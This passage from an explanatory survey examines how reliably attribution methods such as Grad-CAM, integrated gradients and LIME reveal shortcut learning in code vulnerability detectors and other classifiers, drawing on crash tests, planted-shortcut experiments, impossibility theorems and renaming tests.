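where $M$ is the accuracy on the original code, $M_a$ is the accuracy on version $a$ and $P(a)$ is that version's weight. For LineVul, the weighted average is 58.71%, so $c$ is (58.71 − 93.09)/93.09, a loss of about 37%. The abstract gives losses of up to 30%, and the results section gives up to 60%, which matches CodeT5+'s loss on the worst single version.

The weighted averages correctly predicted which version of LineVul would do best on the new projects, Chromium and Debian. The ordinary version had a weighted average of 59% and scored 50% on the new projects. The version trained on pre-split tokens averaged 65% and scored 55%, and the one trained on uniform formatting averaged 67% and scored 64%. All three did worse than predicted, so rewriting old code doesn't reproduce every difference between projects.

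Imgrund and colleagues used Grad-CAM to rank the lines in ReVeal's input. A flawed line came first in 43% of the vulnerable functions, compared with an estimated 27% for a random order, and was among the top five in 68%, compared with 58%. Cheng and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did worse than random selection on ReVeal and BigVul, but they measured how much of the flawed code the top nodes covered, while Imgrund and colleagues checked only whether at least one flawed line ranked near the top. Each group also trained its own detectors, and the two may have labelled the flawed lines differently.

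### Using crashes as a reference

Labels taken from fixes can be wrong or incomplete, so Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, compared the highlighted lines with actual crashes. They used a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs to try to make other software fail, and aimed it at the ten highest-scoring lines in each function. After a crash, they checked how many of the highlighted lines had run and how close those lines were to the point of failure.

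They applied four attribution methods to the graph detectors Devign and ReVeal, and also tested LineVul and VulDeeLocator with their built-in explanations. The code came from old versions of three open-source programs that were not in the training data. The average results were:

| Source of the highlighted lines | Highlighted lines that ran before the crash | Distance to the crash, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
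| Random | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% | 0.077 |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% | 0.088 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.26% | 0.097 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.54% | 0.094 |
| LineVul | 9.97% | 0.084 |

Grad-CAM did worse on both measures than every method except random selection. But when the researchers removed the ten lines that each method scored highest, ReVeal's performance fell most for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. So the lines that Grad-CAM highlighted seem to have mattered to ReVeal, even though many had little to do with the crash.

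Ganz and colleagues prefer the crash test because the removal test uses the detector to judge an explanation of that same detector. They compare the problem to an image classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. Removing the water would lower the classifier's accuracy, so an explanation that highlighted water would do well in the removal test. Such an explanation is useful for finding shortcuts, though not for locating bugs, so Grad-CAM's poor result in the crash test is not a reason to reject it for finding codebase-specific reliance. The removal test isn't conclusive either, since the shortened code may be unlike the training data.

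The crash test also misses flaws that the fuzzer can't reach or that don't cause a crash, and a crash may come from a different bug. The Grad-CAM results come only from graph networks, and Grad-CAM could do worse in the last layer of a CodeBERT-type classifier, where most gradients are zero.

Unlike these experiments, the user study in *WheaCha* (2023) asked people to judge the models. Participants used explanations to try to identify faulty code models, including some that had learned spurious correlations. They were much more accurate with WheaCha, which looks for the parts of a program that determine the prediction, than with integrated gradients or SHAP. The study did not test Grad-CAM, but it suggests that the choice of explanation method can affect whether people notice a faulty code model.

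## Tests in which the shortcut is known

If a heatmap of a vulnerability detector highlights the wrong line, the detector may have learned the wrong thing, or the heatmap may misrepresent what it learned. Researchers can tell which by planting a shortcut. They add a token or an image patch that predicts the label, train a model on the altered data, and check that the model depends on the addition. If an attribution method then fails to highlight the addition, the error is in the method.

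### Planted tokens in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran tests with known shortcuts on film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They also show that attribution methods can disagree widely about a single BERT prediction. In one sentence about a film, the name "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against it, depending on the method.

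They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts, inserted new tokens into the copies, and set the labels by one of three rules:

- **Single token:** `#0` means label 0 and `#1` means label 1.
- **Token in context:** `#0` and `#1` determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-token rules, they also put only one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the model had to learn the combination.

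The next test used only texts that contained a shortcut. Models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The first group must have used the planted tokens, because nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

Bastings and colleagues compared gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, but did not test Grad-CAM. The table shows each method's precision on full-length film reviews. Precision is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked first (for the single-token rule) or in the top two (for the context rule). The LSTM is a recurrent network.

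| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, from mask or unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, from padding | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
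| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients. Each token has one gradient for every number in its embedding, and the developer must combine them into a single score. If the gradients are 3, −3, 1 and −1, their average is 0, but their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 4.5. The length worked very well on BERT, but it is never negative, so it can't show which class a token supports.

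The choice of blank input mattered just as much for integrated gradients. On BERT, precision for a single token fell from 0.99 to 0.28 when the blank input was padding instead of the mask token. Li and colleagues used integrated gradients on CodeBERT, a closely related model, so a different blank input might have changed their finding that self-defined names often rank first.

A method that finds a single token can also fail on a slightly more complex rule. On the LSTM, gradient times input was perfect when the label depended on one token but had a precision of 0.35 when it depended on two.

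Gradient times input, the closest of these methods to Grad-CAM, had a precision of 0.29 to 0.59 on BERT across all datasets and rules. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions, then multiplies them by hidden activations instead of embeddings, so it could do better or worse. Bastings and colleagues published their altered datasets and models, so other researchers could run Grad-CAM on them.

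The experiment is also easier than finding a private name in real code. The planted tokens always determine the label and appear in about a sixth of the training texts. A prefix such as `qv` would be much rarer and would sometimes point to the wrong label, so a classifier would probably combine it with other evidence. The ranking of the methods also may not hold for models newer than BERT and LSTMs.

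### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used only images: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

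To confirm that a model used the signal, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the model then assigned to the planted class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% changed to that class and "normal" if, for every signal, fewer than 10% did. The same measurement would work for code. A researcher could add the `qv_` prefix to function names from other projects and count how many predictions changed from "safe" to "vulnerable".

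The attribution methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network). Grad-CAM was not among them. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, using a measure of visual similarity. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for images with the hospital tag were:

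| Method | Hands: model uses tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Knees: model uses tag | Knees: model ignores tag | Dogs: model uses tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

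All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal for the model that ignored the tag than for the model that used it. A high score on a suspicious feature can therefore be a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

The researchers also simulated a user who has only images without the tag, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert this user to the problem. Their figures support this less clearly, because for three of the methods the similarity between the spurious and normal models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare with, and a changed heatmap doesn't show that a hospital tag is the cause.

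In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw only predictions gave the model that relied on a spurious signal a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3 in both cases. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

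*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, arguing in its title that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution to confirm a suspected signal, by choosing inputs that contain it and explaining the class it is supposed to indicate. For a codebase, that means first listing its private names and then scoring functions that contain them.

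### Grad-CAM in tests on images

The earlier paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did include Grad-CAM. It tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In one check, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that stays the same in either case can't help anyone debug the model.

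Grad-CAM passed both checks because its maps changed. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that Selvaraju and colleagues had shown to crowd workers, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes Guided Grad-CAM as essentially an edge detector.

Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse. The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation do equally well.

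Passing the randomisation check is also only a minimum requirement. In the last layer of a BERT-type classifier, for example, Grad-CAM can give positive scores to positions that have no effect on the output. Randomising the final weights would change those scores, so Grad-CAM could pass the check while still highlighting the wrong tokens.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared Grad-CAM with a simpler method. They removed the 196 patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then masked the patches that each method ranked highest. The table gives the average fall in confidence for three versions of the same transformer, one trained on labelled images from the start and two (DINO and MAE) trained first on images without labels:

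| Patches masked | Supervised, Grad-CAM | Supervised, removal | DINO, Grad-CAM | DINO, removal | MAE, Grad-CAM | MAE, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In most cases, masking Grad-CAM's top patches had about half as much effect as masking the rival method's. But the rival method had an advantage because it ranks patches by the effect of removing them, which is nearly what the test measures. The table also has no random ranking for comparison, and applying Grad-CAM to the transformer differently might have given another result.

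The two methods also disagreed about which images involved a shortcut. For each method, Kang and colleagues computed a ratio comparing the importance of patches outside the labelled object with that of patches inside it. The correlation between the Grad-CAM and removal ratios was between about −0.01 and 0.33. They conclude that Grad-CAM is not a suitable substitute for removal. However, they did not know the true shortcuts in these images, so the low agreement doesn't establish which method was right.

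A shortcut can cause an error by being absent from the input. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one such image, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. The missing square caused the error, and Grad-CAM could not highlight something that was not in the image.

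A vulnerability detector could make the same kind of error. If it has learned that vulnerable functions contain the prefix `qv`, it may label a vulnerable function from another project "safe" because the prefix is missing. A heatmap of that function can't mark the missing prefix, because it only marks tokens that are present.

Bacha and George found the red square by searching the training data. For each training image, they calculated how a small update to the network's weights would change its error on that image and on the misclassified image, then compared the two effects. The most influential images showed sheep with the red square. They then calculated which pixels of those images contributed most to the influence, and the map highlighted the square. A developer who already suspected the square could instead run Grad-CAM on a training image that contains it.

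### Screening cues and editing them out

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for unknown shortcuts in text without using attribution scores. Their main dataset was MNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, kept the patterns that were statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten.

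A pattern can predict the label in a dataset without the classifier using it, so the next step checks whether the classifier relies on the pattern. This check uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one it usually goes with. For instance, a negative word such as "never" in the second sentence often goes with the label "contradiction", so the check uses pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but doesn't contradict the first. The pattern passes if the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

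The errors could still have another cause, such as a topic that often comes with negative words. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The pattern's code confirmed that it was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the meaning. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. Some of the results were:

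| Pattern | Associated label | Average change, percentage points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negative word in the second sentence | Contradicts | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" first, "no" or "none" second | Contradicts | −6.8 | Yes | No |
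| "Always", "all" or "every" first, "never", "none" or "no" second | Contradicts | −7.4 | No | No |

In total, nine patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. This difference shows that a measure calculated only from the dataset, such as Cond-Idf, can't establish what a particular model has learned. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about the last pattern, which had the strongest association with its label. But its average effect of −7.4 points is about as large as those of some patterns that passed. It occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm an effect.

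The method also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. Edits that could remove several at once showed that both models used all ten. Some of the patterns are clear shortcuts, such as mentions of a religion or ethnic group, but the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity. The edits can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether the pattern is spurious.

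On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise and criticism are part of the task. BERT may still use those words. If an edit replaces "awful" with "dreadful", the prediction may stay the same because BERT treats both as negative. For the same reason, replacing `qv_copy` with another name from the same project would be a poor test of whether a detector relies on that project's names.

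The screening step would often have too few examples in code. Only four of the 40 invented `qv_` functions are safe. Suppose a detector wrongly calls 10% of other safe functions vulnerable. If the prefix made no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm among the four would be 34%, and the chance of three or more would be 0.4%. The screen could therefore detect strong reliance but not weak reliance. If a name occurred only in vulnerable functions, there would be no counterexamples, and a developer would have to create some by editing code.

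In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted rewrites kept the correct label. But a rewrite can change other properties of a sentence, and if it removes several patterns at once, the measured fall may exaggerate the effect of each one. The method also can't find shortcuts that don't fit into a true-or-false test, such as topic or writing style.

### What the scores leave out

Even accurate scores describe only one prediction by one trained model. A detector might rely on `qv` in a short function and ignore it in a long one that contains stronger evidence. Retraining can also change the scores, because two equally accurate models may rely on different clues that usually occur together, such as a project's prefix and its formatting. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

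Separate scores also don't capture how tokens jointly affect the prediction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The ordered-pair experiment shows that a heatmap can highlight the right tokens without showing how the model uses them. With BERT on short film reviews, the length of the gradient found both planted tokens every time. But every text with that shortcut contains both tokens, so a reader would see the same two highlights for label 0 and label 1 and couldn't tell from them that the order matters. In C, `free(p)` followed by a use of `p` is a serious flaw, while the reverse order is usually harmless, and a heatmap might highlight the same tokens in both.

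Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more specific limit. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete in their sense if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

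Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $x$ is the real input and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. For integrated gradients, the baseline is usually a single blank input. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, the method scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.

In a model with one feature, the feature's score must be $f(x)$ minus the output for the blank input, so it may not reflect how small changes to the input affect the output. If the output rises from 0 at the blank input to 3 and then stays flat around the real input, the score is 3, although small changes have no effect. If the output instead rises and falls back to 0 at the real input, where it is still falling steeply, the score is 0, although small changes have a large effect.

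Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any model type flexible enough to take such shapes, which includes ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and decides whether the model responds to changes in that feature near the real input. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, each for the least favourable model. They prove that

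$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof assumes continuous inputs, but the researchers say it extends to discrete inputs that, like tokens, can take more than a few values.

This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with integrated gradients finding some planted tokens, but a user can't count on similar success with an unfamiliar model. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

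The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM because it is not complete. In the earlier `ZkPeer` example, its three pair scores add up to about 0.92, while the logit is 1.65. But falling outside the theorems doesn't make Grad-CAM reliable, and its averaging causes other errors.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and running the model on each version. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too quickly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A developer who only wants to know whether a particular name matters can try far fewer changes.

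### Deleting tokens and renaming them

Perturbation tests measure the model's response directly, but the result depends on how the input is changed. The simplest change, deleting a token, can create an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing, a problem called missingness bias. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a convolutional network classified a partly masked panda as a football. A vision transformer still classified it correctly because it can leave out the masked patches.

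A transformer for code can also leave out tokens, but the remaining text may no longer be a program. Deleting `qv_copy_name` from the example function leaves `char *(const char *src) {`, which is not valid C. Deleting `strcpy` leaves `(buf, src);`, which is valid but copies nothing, so the flaw is gone. A fall in the "vulnerable" logit would make sense after the second deletion, but after the first it could be due to the broken syntax. Replacing the token with a mask has a similar drawback. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME usually worked better on BERT with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, and suggested that this is because the mask token doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the classification task.

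Deleting one token at a time can also miss a shortcut that occurs more than once. Suppose a function contains `qv` twice, and either occurrence is enough to raise the logit by 3. Deleting only one of them leaves the logit unchanged, so each gets a score of zero, even though deleting both would lower the logit by 3.

Consistent renaming avoids much of this in code. If the developer replaces a name everywhere it occurs, including in calls from other files, the program still compiles, normally behaves the same, and looks like ordinary code. Such edits are rarely possible in prose, because replacing most words changes the meaning somewhat.

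The new name can also affect the logit, so it is better to try several. Suppose the detector gives the original function a logit of 2.0, and five neutral names give 1.1, 1.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4. All five are well below 2.0, and their average is 1.2, so the original name adds about 0.8 compared with these alternatives. Renaming `src` in the same way would show how much the logit moves when an ordinary name changes. The logit is more informative than the predicted class, which might stay "vulnerable" under every name.

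Some replacement names would spoil the test. A name like `safe_copy` suggests a label, and a meaningless string may be as rare as the name it replaces. Placeholders such as `VAR1` can also be unfamiliar, unless the detector saw them in training. The tokenizer may also split the new name into a different number of tokens, which shifts the position of every later token and can push the end of a long function past the model's length limit.

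Renaming can also remove proper evidence, such as the hint in the name `unchecked_len`. A developer can't rename library functions such as `strcpy` without changing the program, so a better test for these is to insert a call where it can't run, as in the dead-code experiments on FlakyLens.

A small effect from renaming one function doesn't rule out reliance on the codebase. If the project's other names also begin with `qv_`, the detector can still use that prefix, so the developer should rename all of them together as well as one at a time. Even then, the comments and formatting may identify the project.
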